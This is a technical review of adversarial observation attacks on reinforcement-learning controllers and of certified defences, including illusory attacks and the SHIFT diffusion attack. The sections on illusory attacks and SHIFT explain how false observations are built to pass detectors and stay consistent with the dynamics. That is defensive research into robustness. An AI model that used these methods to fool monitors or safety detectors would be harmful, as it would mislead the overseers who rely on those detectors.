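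CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than those of plain MBPO, but every certificate got worse as the horizon grew. CAROL no longer gave a good bound at 10 steps on Ant or at 20 steps on HalfCheetah. Episodes in these environments normally last up to 1,000 steps, and 10 steps of Ant cover half a second of movement. "Episode-level" therefore describes the kind of quantity CAROL bounds and doesn't mean that the bound covers a full episode.

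Yang and colleagues attribute this to worst-case attacks accumulating over time, along with the excess width that the boxes gain at each step. Ant is especially hard because its state has many dimensions. Model error seems to matter less. When they set ε_E to zero, as if the model were perfect, the certified rewards rose and Walker2d kept a reasonable bound over longer horizons, but the general pattern hardly changed.

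A certificate might look good only because the policy has adapted to the model it was trained with. To test this, and to compare CAROL with methods that have no model, Yang and colleagues trained five more models on data from random policies and recomputed the certificates with those. CAROL's certified rewards were slightly worse than with its own model, but still comparable, and consistently better than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. This suggests that CAROL's policies really are easier to certify, but it does not make the bounds more trustworthy, because a model trained on random movements may predict a running robot badly.

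For one policy, Yang and colleagues also compared the bound with the reward under a MAD attack from the same starting state. The bound always stayed below the reward, as it should, and the gap widened with the horizon. The comparison cannot show whether the gap widened because the bound became looser or because MAD fell further short of the worst possible attack.

### Rewards under an actual attack

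The tests with real attacks used budgets from 0.05 to 0.075, which is 13 to 19 times the budget of the main certificates. The table gives the average reward over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under MAD.

| Robot and budget | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
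| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL had the highest reward under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, although its lead over SA-PPO on Ant is smaller than the spread between episodes. On HalfCheetah, CAROL still lost about a third of its reward. SA-PPO did best on Walker2d, but the attack was a weak test there, since even the undefended MBPO agent lost only 5% of its reward.

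MAD is also a weak attack. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a robust agent on Ant kept its full score under MAD but fell below zero under PA-AD. CAROL was not tested against PA-AD or any other trained attacker, so it could still have a serious weakness on Ant despite its high reward there under MAD. Ant is also the robot for which its certificate fails first.

### Later work on verifying learned models

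Several later methods use parts of this approach. *Canopy* (2024) applies intervals to congestion control, where a program decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. It passes intervals for the last few observations through the controller, checks whether the range of outputs satisfies a required property, and uses the result in training. It certifies the controller's decision but does not use a learned model of the network to follow the consequences.

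CAROL's robots observe lists of numbers. When a robot observes camera images instead, verification also requires working out which images a range of states can produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to generate the camera image from the physical state. The equations of motion are already known, so the network replaces only the camera. The first part of its loss is the squared pixel error, with more weight on pixels that change the controller's action when hidden. The second part is the squared difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

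Earlier image generators for this purpose also took a random input to make their images more varied. A verifier has to allow for a wide range of these inputs, which makes the set of possible images far too large. Geng and colleagues removed the random input. On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, their verifier's bounds on how safely the system met its requirements were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with one of the earlier generators.

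They also split boxes more efficiently. When a box is too wide for a clear answer, their method usually cuts it along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. On CartPole, this left 8.18% of the starting states undecided at the time limit, compared with 21.88% when every variable was halved.

The proof covers only the system with generated images. Unlike CAROL, it does not allow for the difference between the learned model and reality, so the real car could behave differently. The boxes represent uncertainty about where the system starts, so to cover an observation attack, the verifier would also have to widen the images by the attacker's budget, which would loosen the bounds further.

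*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large image network unchanged and pushes zonotopes only through the smaller policy network behind it. The resulting guarantee limits how far the robot's actions can deviate when the camera moves. It holds with a stated probability for camera positions drawn from a given distribution, which an attacker would not follow.

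Unlike CAROL, none of these methods uses learned dynamics to bound the total reward under an observation attack. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe tools for checking single decisions as the most mature. Methods that cover many steps need dynamics that are known or that the verifier can approximate conservatively, and the survey finds that a typical method gives looser bounds as the horizon grows. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for building world models for formal analysis from the start, with measurable error. Other recent work, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), certifies rewards by adding random noise to the observations, which requires no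 model of the dynamics.

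## Certificates that do not learn the dynamics

CAROL's guarantee depends on a bound on the learned model's error, and nobody can fully check that bound. Certificates that use no learned model avoid this problem, but they may cover only one decision, assume a limit on the attacker's total effort over the episode, or require an exact simulator.

### The action with the best guaranteed value

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extends the 2019 method for avoiding an obstacle whose position an attacker has falsified. Its algorithm, CARRL, works with a DQN already trained in the ordinary way. For each action, it computes a lower bound on Q over every state within the attacker's budget of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. This is the maximin rule, applied without using history.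 CARRL's bound covers all the possible states, whereas Sun and Zheng apply the rule to a sample of them, which can miss the worst one.

CARRL computes the bound in much the same way as CROWN, but the two lines around a ReLU are always parallel. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). The lower bound on the network's output then becomes a linear function of the observation, with some weights A and a constant c, and its minimum has a simple formula:

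$$Q_l(\hat s,a)=c+\sum_i A_i\hat s_i-\sum_i |A_i|\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each sensor i has its own budget εᵢ, which is zero if the attacker cannot falsify that sensor. The bound loosens as the budgets grow. In the example, the lower line reaches −0.75 at z = −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

CARRL also computes upper bounds, which limit how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. Suppose the value of braking is between 3 and 5 and the value of advancing is between −2 and 9. CARRL brakes because braking has the higher lower bound. In the true state, advancing may be worth as much as 9 and braking as little as 3, so the certificate guarantees that braking is at most 6 points worse than the best action.

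This secures only one decision, because Q is the expected return if the agent sees the true state from the next step onward. The bound therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid the route near the bomb in Liang and colleagues' example.

Guarantees for single decisions give a guarantee for the whole episode only under strict conditions. If the Q-values were exactly optimal and the gap in value between the chosen action and the best one were never more than g, the total discounted loss could not exceed g/(1−γ), or 100g at γ = 0.99. But CARRL calculates this gap only for the observation it has just received. To limit later gaps in advance, a defender needs a dynamics model to work out which states an attack could lead to.

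The certificate also assumes that the DQN has learned the optimal values. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will not learn them exactly. If its values may be wrong by up to α, the guaranteed gap grows by 2α, but the choice of action stays the same.

In CartPole with a limit of 200 steps, an attacker who could shift each sensor value by 0.075 reduced the ordinary DQN's average reward from 200 to 105. CARRL restored the average reward to 200 when it assumed a budget of 0.1. In a simulation where a robot had to avoid a pedestrian, larger assumed budgets reduced collisions, but above about 0.2 the reward fell sharply. With an assumed budget of 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

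These scores are empirical and do not follow from the certificate. The attacker took a single gradient step and assumed that the agent used the ordinary DQN rule, so the attack did not adapt to the defence. Loose bounds were not the main limitation, since a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time in the pedestrian task for budgets below 0.1.

### Policy smoothing and the attacker who adapts

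*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward directly. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in training and at run time, and the policy acts on the noisy result.

The idea comes from image classification. Suppose a classifier labels noisy copies of a clean image correctly with probability p. An attacker who alters the image by a distance of at most B shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the original. This overlap limits how far the probability of a correct label can fall.

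In an episode, the attacker can react to the noise. Suppose the agent moves left when the noise makes its first reading low and right when the noise makes it high. The attacker sees the move, then lowers the second reading by 0.5 after a left move and raises it by 0.5 after a right move. Over many episodes, the pairs of readings form a cloud whose two halves are shifted in opposite directions. The classifier proof compares two clouds of the same shape, so it does not apply here.

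Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in three steps:

1. They show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some fixed choice does at least as much harm.
2. They take the last two perturbations and fix everything that happened before them. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the combined size of the two perturbations matters. The attacker can apply all of it at the earlier step without changing the worst-case probability.
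3. They repeat this until the attacker spends the whole budget on the first observation. Such an attacker has nothing to react to, so the cloud keeps its shape and the classifier formula holds again.

The result applies to any event with probability p when there is no attack, such as winning a game:

$$P(\text{event under attack})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives these guaranteed probabilities:

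| Probability without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

To certify a total reward, the defender applies the formula to many events and adds up the results. In CartPole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. If 99% of unattacked episodes last all 200 steps, the probability of reaching any given step is at least 0.91 under an attack with B = σ, which guarantees an average of about 181 steps.

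The proof makes no assumption about how the environment works. Kumar and colleagues point out that it covers partially observed environments and those where the next state depends on more than the current state and action. The dynamics affect the certificate only through p, which the defender estimates by running the smoothed agent without an attack. The experiments used 10,000 attack-free episodes for each certificate, with 95% confidence.

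### What the budget measures

B is the maximum size of the attack over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of every change to every observed value at every step. The attacker can concentrate these changes at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball in Pong is close to the paddle.

A small change at every step therefore uses a lot of budget. A CartPole episode has four sensor values at each of 200 steps, or 800 numbers. Shifting each by 0.075, as the attacker in Everett and colleagues' paper could, takes a budget of 0.075 × √800, or 2.1. At σ = 0.6, one of the noise levels tested, this is about 3.5σ, which would lower the guaranteed average in the CartPole example from 181 steps to about 23.

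Images use up the budget even faster. One round of Pong lasts about 100 steps with 7,056 pixels each. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one grey level takes a budget of about 3.3. More noise would let the certificate cover a larger budget, but it would also make the game harder to play, which would lower p.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks and plotted the certified reward against the budget. On CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This may mean that the certificates are loose, or that the attack was weak because an attacker cannot predict the noise in the agent's next observation.

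The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The formula is exact for the worst possible environment, in which one early perturbation can decide all later rewards. In Pong, each round starts almost afresh, so a perturbation in one round has little effect on the next.

This knowledge of the dynamics would strengthen the guarantee. Suppose an agent plays 25 rounds, wins each with probability 0.95 when there is no attack, and faces a total attack budget of B = σ. If an early perturbation might affect every round, the guarantee is a 0.74 chance of winning each round, or 18.5 wins on average. If the rounds are known to be independent, the attacker has to divide the budget among them. The most harmful division gives each round 0.2σ, and the guarantee is then about 23 wins on average.

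Other methods use the same kind of smoothing. *CROP* (2021) bounds the expected reward by limiting how fast the smoothed reward can change as the perturbation grows. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives Kumar and colleagues' certificate as a special case of a more general optimisation problem. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) applies the formula to percentiles of the reward. For example, with B = σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack.

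### Whether the attacker is weaker than CAROL's

Yang and colleagues describe the attack model in policy smoothing as weaker than CAROL's, and list the method among those whose perturbations are "stochastic rather than adversarial". The second description is wrong because the defender adds the random noise, while the attacker chooses its perturbation deliberately and may base it on all earlier states, actions and noise.

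The proof holds only if the attacker chooses each perturbation before the defender draws the noise for that step. CAROL's boxes, by contrast, cover even an attacker who could foresee the environment's noise.

The two budgets also cover different attacks. CAROL's main certificates allow a change of 1/255 to every value at every step. On Hopper, which has 11 observed values, such an attack uses a total budget of 0.04 over 10 steps and 0.41 over 1,000 steps. A smoothing certificate for a budget of 0.04 would therefore cover CAROL's attacker for 10 steps, but no fixed total budget covers that attacker for an unlimited time. The same certificate would also cover an attacker who shifts a single reading by 0.04, ten times what CAROL allows.

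"Weaker" is therefore fair only for long attacks that alter every observation. A certificate for all 1,000 steps on Hopper would probably need noise of about 0.4 or more to be useful. Noise a quarter of that size seriously degraded a Hopper policy in Yang and Xu's tests, although that policy had not been trained with noise. Yang and colleagues did not compare CAROL with policy smoothing in their experiments.

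### Certifying safety with an exact simulator

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) certify that an agent stays out of unsafe states, such as a car crash, instead of bounding its reward. They argue that safety must be defined by the true state, because whether two cars have collided depends on their positions, not on the pixels in a camera image.

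Their method, partially supervised reinforcement learning, splits the policy into two parts. The first predicts the true state, a short list of numbers, from the image, and the second chooses an action from that prediction. The first part learns from images paired with their true states, so the defender must know the true state during training, but not afterwards.

The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the defender can already simulate the result of any action in any state, so it does not need to learn the dynamics. The certificate comes from a tree search. At each state, the verifier computes which actions an attacker within the budget could cause, simulates each one, and continues from the resulting states. If no branch reaches an unsafe state before the horizon, no attacker within the budget can make the agent reach one in that time.

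Because each branch follows an exact state, errors do not build up as they do in CAROL's boxes, but there may be too many branches to explore. With five actions and 15 steps, the number ranges from one, if no allowed perturbation can change the action, to about 30 billion, if an attacker can cause any action at every step. A search that runs out of time proves nothing about the branches it has not explored.

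Wu and colleagues report that combining the split policy with adversarial training improved certified safety. The agents also earned a high reward when not under attack and still predicted the true state well. The certificate would not apply directly to unpredictable traffic, where the same action can lead to many next states.

### The guarantees compared

| Method | Guarantee | Attack budget | Horizon | Assumption about the environment |
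|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | The action is at most a known amount worse than the best one | Separate limit for each sensor | One decision | The DQN's values are correct |
| Kumar and colleagues | Lower bound on expected total reward | One total for the episode | Whole episode, up to 999 steps in tests | It behaves as it did in the unattacked test episodes |
| Wu and colleagues | No unsafe state | Limit on the change to each image | Chosen in advance, limited by the number of branches | It is deterministic and the defender can simulate it exactly |
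| CAROL | Lower bound on expected total reward | Same limit for every value at every step | Poor by 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah | The learned model's error stays within a known bound, and noise does not depend on state or action |

With a learned model, CAROL can follow the effects of a new attack at every step without an exact simulator. If interference is brief in a long episode, policy smoothing gives a more useful guarantee, and its assumption is easier to check. If an attacker alters every camera image for hundreds of steps, the attack soon exceeds the total budget that policy smoothing covers, CAROL's bounds become too loose, and the tree search of Wu and colleagues may have too many branches to finish.

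## Attacks that stay consistent with the dynamics

The certificates, like most of the other defences, assume that an attacker can change observations only by a limited amount. An attacker who has taken over a camera feed can show any image, and the risk of detection may be the only constraint. Defences that use a dynamics model look for observations that do not fit what came before. In the slow-drift example, the attacker got past a Kalman filter by keeping each false reading close to the filter's prediction. Other attacks show the agent an entire false history that the dynamics allow.

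### Why a perfect illusion passes every test

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define a perfect illusory attack by its effect on the agent's record of an episode. Let h be the full series of observations and actions. The attack is perfect if every possible record is exactly as likely with the attacker as without, although the true return is lower:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\text{attack}}(h)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{clean}}(h)\big]=0,\qquad J_{\text{attack}}<J_{\text{clean}}$$

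J is the expected return. WISER measures surprise with the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A detector's only input is h. If h has the same distribution with and without an attack, any alarm rule, even one that uses a perfect dynamics model, goes off equally often in both cases, so a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate detects 3% of attacks.

Small differences between the distributions help the defender only a little at first, but the divergence adds up over time. By Pinsker's inequality, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats over the episode limits the defender's advantage to 10 percentage points. At 0.001 nats per step, the divergence reaches 0.5 nats after 500 steps, and the limit rises to 50 points.

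Suppose a robot starts each episode to the left of its charger with probability 0.25 and to the right with probability 0.75. It earns 1 if it moves towards the charger and 0 otherwise, so its average return without an attack is 1. An attacker who always reports the opposite side reduces the return to 0. However, the robot then appears to start on the left in 75% of episodes instead of 25%, and a defender who counts how often it starts on each side will notice.

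To avoid this, the attacker reports "right" whenever the robot is on the left, but reports "left" in only a third of the episodes when it is on the right. "Left" then appears in 25% of episodes, as usual. The robot moves the correct way only when it is on the right and the attacker reports "right", which happens in half of all episodes. The return is 0.5, so staying undetectable halves the damage. If both sides were equally likely, the attacker could swap them every time and remain undetectable.

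Franzmeyer and colleagues divide the detector's task into three checks:

- whether the environment can produce each observation at all;
- whether each observation follows the last observation and action with the right probability;
- whether still earlier observations carry extra information about the next one, which they should not if the agent normally sees the full state.

DP-DQN's purifier uses the kind of knowledge that the first check requires, and the Kalman filter's alarm performs a version of the second check. A perfect illusory attack passes all three checks.

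Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that some environments allow no perfect attack. For example, if every episode starts in the same known state and nothing is random, the agent's actions determine every later observation, so any false one contradicts the dynamics. In arguing that attacks can be undetectable, they also assume that the agent does not receive its true rewards while running, because a fall in reward could reveal the attack.

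### Illusions in control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks for four simulated tasks whose starting states vary symmetrically around a central point. The attacker first reports the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely. It then shows the agent a simulation that starts from the mirrored state and responds to the agent's actions.

In CartPole, the attacker shows the agent a simulated pole that leans right when the real pole leans left. The agent pushes the cart right to get under the pole it sees, which steadies the simulated pole and makes the real one fall faster. This attack needs no training, but it does require an accurate simulator and complete control over the agent's observations.

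Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, balances damage against stealth. It is rewarded for lowering the agent's return and penalised for reporting observations far from what the dynamics predict. Unlike the perfect attack, it stays within a budget.

The detector scored how unusual each step was compared with unattacked runs, and a CUSUM rule turned the scores into an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the detector to give false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table gives the average return, with the detection rate in brackets. The two learned attacks had a budget of 0.2 on observations scaled by their largest value.

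| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detection rates for the perfect attack match the false-alarm rates, as the theory requires. The attack removed between 29% of the return (in Hopper) and almost all of it (in HalfCheetah). The learned illusory attack did more damage in three of the four tasks, probably because it selects false observations for their effect instead of just running a simulation. Its low detection rates apply only to this detector, and a better one might catch it. On HalfCheetah, the detector raised fewer alarms under this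 attack than under no attack, possibly because the false observations were unusually easy to predict. A detector could also treat unusual predictability as a warning sign.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested existing methods for making policies robust, including policy smoothing and ATLA, and reported that they did little against the learned illusory attack.

People did not notice the illusory attacks either. Ten graduate students watched a video of the normal system and then judged whether short clips showed the same system. They flagged as different 34% of the clean clips, 32% of those with learned illusory attacks and more than 80% of those with ordinary attacks. Ten people are enough to show that ordinary attacks look odd, but too few to rule out that someone could spot the illusory ones, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames.

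### False images with a different meaning

Those experiments used short lists of numbers, but *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduced an attack for images, called SHIFT, in November 2025. Sun and Zheng, who built DP-DQN, developed SHIFT with two others. The attacker knows the agent's policy and defence and sees the true state.

The SHIFT paper argues that attacks with a pixel budget fail against purifiers because these attacks leave the meaning of the image intact. A change of 15/255 makes a street scene look grainy but leaves every pedestrian in place, so a diffusion model can remove the grain. SHIFT has no pixel budget and instead requires each false image to be realistic, meaning close to some state that the environment can reach.

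SHIFT has two variants. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is walking. SHIFT-O generates each false image from the true history, removing the pedestrian and leaving the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I generates each image from what the agent has already observed, including earlier false images. It shows the car already past the crossing and continues this imaginary drive from there. Both variants make the car drive on and hit the pedestrian.

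The table gives scores averaged over ten games. In each pair, the first score is for an attack at every step and the second is for an attack at a quarter of the steps. Without a defence or an attack, the agent scored 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. CAR-DQN is another method that trains for robustness without a dynamics model.

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
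|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 19.6 | 12.2 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.4 / 27.6 | 19.4 / 19.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | 20.2 / 20.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | 15.0 / 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 28.0 | 10.6 / 7.4 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | −20.6 / −20.2 | 22.0 / 31.0 | 19.2 / 14.6 |

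DMBP did best against SHIFT-O in most cases, but no agent won at Pong under either variant. The Freeway scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that moved forward whatever the screen showed scored 21.6 in Sun and Zheng's earlier tests. DMBP did about as well as that agent under constant SHIFT-O attack, and worse under SHIFT-I.

The results were similar in two other environments. In AirSim, a driving simulator, an unattacked agent scored 40.3, while an agent using DMBP scored 20.8 under constant SHIFT-O attack and 6.2 under SHIFT-I. In a highway task with continuous actions, the agent using DMBP scored 16.8 under MAD, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

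### Why DMBP resists occasional attacks by one variant

In Freeway, DMBP scored 31.0 when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps, but only 14.6 when SHIFT-I did. The main reason is that SHIFT-O, unlike SHIFT-I, shows the true frame between attacks. This gives DMBP a correct input on most steps and a mostly correct history when the next attack comes.

SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames between attacks so that the imaginary game continues without a break, but it steers them towards harmful actions only during attacks. The "quarter" counts only the steps with steering, and almost everything the agent observes is false. The observation therefore agrees with DMBP's history, so DMBP has little to correct.

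Tests at other frequencies support this explanation. DMBP's average scores were:

| Share of steps attacked | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.6 | −20.4 | 31.6 | 13.8 |
| 25% | −9.8 | −20.2 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| 50% | −12.6 | −20.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 |
| 100% | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

SHIFT-O did more damage the more often it attacked. Attack frequency made no difference to the damage SHIFT-I did in Pong, and in Freeway SHIFT-I did the least damage when it attacked every step. The undefended DQN shows the same pattern in Freeway, so DMBP is not the cause. One possible explanation is that the imaginary traffic does most of the harm by itself, because it is not synchronised with the real cars, and constant steering partly disrupts it.

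### How far the results count against earlier defences

Yang and Xu designed DMBP for robots that observe lists of numbers, so the scores above come from an adaptation to images. DMBP also assumes that errors are small, so its denoising can repair a slightly wrong value but is unlikely to restore a pedestrian missing from the image. With PPO in Pong, the adapted DMBP still scored 20.8 under PGD at 1/255. DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 in Freeway under several pixel attacks with budgets up to 15/255. These results still stand, but SHIFT shows how much the defences depended on the attack having a budget.

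Whether SHIFT changes an image more than a pixel attack does depends on the measure. Suppose an attacker erases a ten-pixel object by changing each of its pixels by half the brightness range. Each change is more than eight times the 15/255 budget, but the square root of the summed squared changes is 1.6, compared with 4.9 for changing all 7,056 pixels of an Atari frame by 15/255. SHIFT-O's images can therefore score as more similar to the true ones than images from a pixel attack, even though they change what the agent should do.

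A belief set is also much less useful without a budget, because every state is then compatible with every observation. Observations can't narrow the set, so only the starting state and the dynamics limit it.

### How well SHIFT hides

The evidence for SHIFT's stealth is weaker than the evidence for its damage. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tested two alarms in Freeway that measure how far brightness has to move to turn one frame into the next. Neither detected SHIFT, while both detected every pixel attack at 15/255. But they also missed PGD and PA-AD at 1/255 and a one-degree rotation of the screen, so they are not very sensitive. They also don't test whether the change between frames follows from the agent's action.

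A third detector looks for images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames and fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. But it was not trained on SHIFT's frames, and a defender who trained it on them might do better.

The paper also measures realism by how accurately an autoencoder reproduces each frame. SHIFT scored much better than the pixel attacks, but this measure favours SHIFT because it uses an autoencoder's error to adjust its images.

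The study did not test an alarm based on frame prediction, such as visual foresight. Such an alarm might catch SHIFT-O, because pedestrians do not vanish between frames. It might also catch SHIFT-I, because when SHIFT-I attacks, it generates the image from a history that omits the agent's latest action. The image may therefore show the result of an action the agent did not take, an inconsistency that a perfect illusory attack would avoid.

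SHIFT's definition of agreement with history is also looser than that of a perfect illusory attack. A frame agrees with the history if it could come next, however unlikely it is. An attacker who removed the pedestrian at every crossing before the car could see them clearly might meet this condition each time, but a defender who saw no pedestrians at a thousand crossings would still have reason to be suspicious.

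### Changing the meaning, fitting the history and staying near the truth

The inventors of SHIFT describe a trilemma. An attacker would like to change the meaning of what the agent observes, keep it consistent with earlier observations and keep it close to the true state. According to them, existing attacks achieve only two of these aims well:

- Small pixel attacks fit the history and stay near the truth, but do not change the meaning.
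- SHIFT-O changes the meaning and keeps most of the scene true, but objects can appear or vanish abruptly.
- SHIFT-I changes the meaning and tells a consistent story, but the story moves away from the truth.

This pattern holds for existing attacks but has not been proved in general, so a better attack might achieve all three aims. In an environment without randomness, the aims conflict. If the agent has seen the true history and knows its own actions, only one next state is possible, so a frame with a different meaning must contradict the dynamics. Randomness gives the attacker more freedom. For example, if a pedestrian steps off the kerb but could have stayed on it, a false image of them still on the kerb fits the history and is almost identical to the true scene.

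Under a slow drift, the readings stay close to the true values at first, but they are no longer close by the time the accumulated offset changes what the agent should do.

### Attackers with their own dynamics models

Illusory attacks and SHIFT both depend on predicting what the agent expects to observe next. The learned illusory attack uses the task's physics engine. SHIFT adapts a diffusion model that other researchers built as a world model for Atari games. The model predicts frames from earlier frames and actions, as the predictor in visual foresight does.

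The illusory attack that Wang and colleagues tested on DreamerV3 can also use a learned model. It looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\delta)}\big[Q(o_t,a)\big]+\lambda\,D(o_t+\delta,\ \hat o_t)$$

The first term is the value of the action the agent will choose. The second is the distance between the false frame and a predicted clean frame ô, and λ sets how much stealth matters. The printed formula has a minus sign before the first term, which would make the attack help the agent. This version keeps a pixel budget, so it cannot show the agent a different scene, and it did only moderate damage to DreamerV3.

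Other attackers use a dynamics model to plan harm without trying to hide it. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, studied teams of agents that control one simulated robot together. In one version of Ant, for example, each of four agents moves one leg. The attacker alters what one or more agents observe, so as to bring the next state as close as possible to a failure state:

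$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ d\big(f(s_t,\ \pi(s_t+\delta)),\ s_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

The attack perturbs only the input to the policy π, while the dynamics model f receives the true state. The model is a deterministic network with four hidden layers, trained on a million steps to minimise squared error. An expert can choose the failure state, such as zero forward speed, or it can be the state that followed the lowest reward in the data. In Ant, at a budget of 0.05, this attack reduced the team's reward by 66% more than the best of three attacks without a dynamics model. Two of those three were random noise, so the baselines were not strong.

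Attacks that used a rough model worked almost as well as those that used an accurate one. Pham and colleagues compared three models with squared errors of 0.33, 0.69 and 0.79 on test data, compared with 1.24 for an untrained network. The roughest model was trained on a single pass through only 200,000 steps. The test covered one agent in one environment.

An attacker can use such a poor model because the attacker only needs to know which change of action brings the robot closer to failure. A detector needs a more accurate model, as the results of SAVIOR and visual foresight show. The attacker loses this advantage when the false observations must also be consistent with the dynamics, because any error in the attacker's model then appears in those observations, where the defender may detect it.

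*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can need little knowledge of the victim. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying and a copy of the task environment, but no access to the victim's network. The attacker fits a small dynamics model to the recordings, learns a score for how far a state is from safe behaviour, and trains a substitute policy. At each step, the attacker searches for the small perturbation of the observation that leads the substitute to the worst predicted state, then shows the perturbed observation to the real agent.

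In one simulated task, a car had to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit. Under the strongest attack, it broke one of these limits on about 257 of 300 steps, compared with 0.1 steps without an attack. Violations can increase sharply even when the return falls only slightly. In another driving simulator, they rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per episode while the return fell from 256.5 to 246.7.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot by altering the numbers that its image encoder passed to the policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random noise of the same size.

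Defences gave mixed results. Smoothing the policy reduced violations, in one case from 96.8 to 0.8 per episode, but could lower the agent's normal return. Training against attacks helped on one task and made another worse. Corrupting the recordings before releasing them increased the errors of the attacker's dynamics model and substitute policy, in some cases up to a hundredfold. But on one driving task, the attack still caused between 0.71 and 1.25 times as many violations as it did with clean recordings.

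### Observations that the attacker cannot change

As a remedy, Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend "reality feedback channels", sensors or data links that the defender has protected against tampering. The argument for undetectability applies only if the attacker controls everything the agent observes, and a trusted sensor adds evidence that the attacker cannot alter.

An early version of the work illustrates this with an agent that navigates by two coloured landmarks. The attacker moves both landmarks in the agent's view, which leads the agent to the wrong place. But the attacker cannot move the walls, so the distance between walls and landmarks looks wrong. An agent that knows the map can detect the attack and navigate by the walls instead.

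The agent can also test its surroundings by making an unusual movement. This exposes prerecorded footage, which does not change in response to the movement. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention that real attackers have used such footage against surveillance cameras. A perfect illusory attack, however, simulates the correct response, so the test detects it only if the agent checks the result with a trusted sensor.

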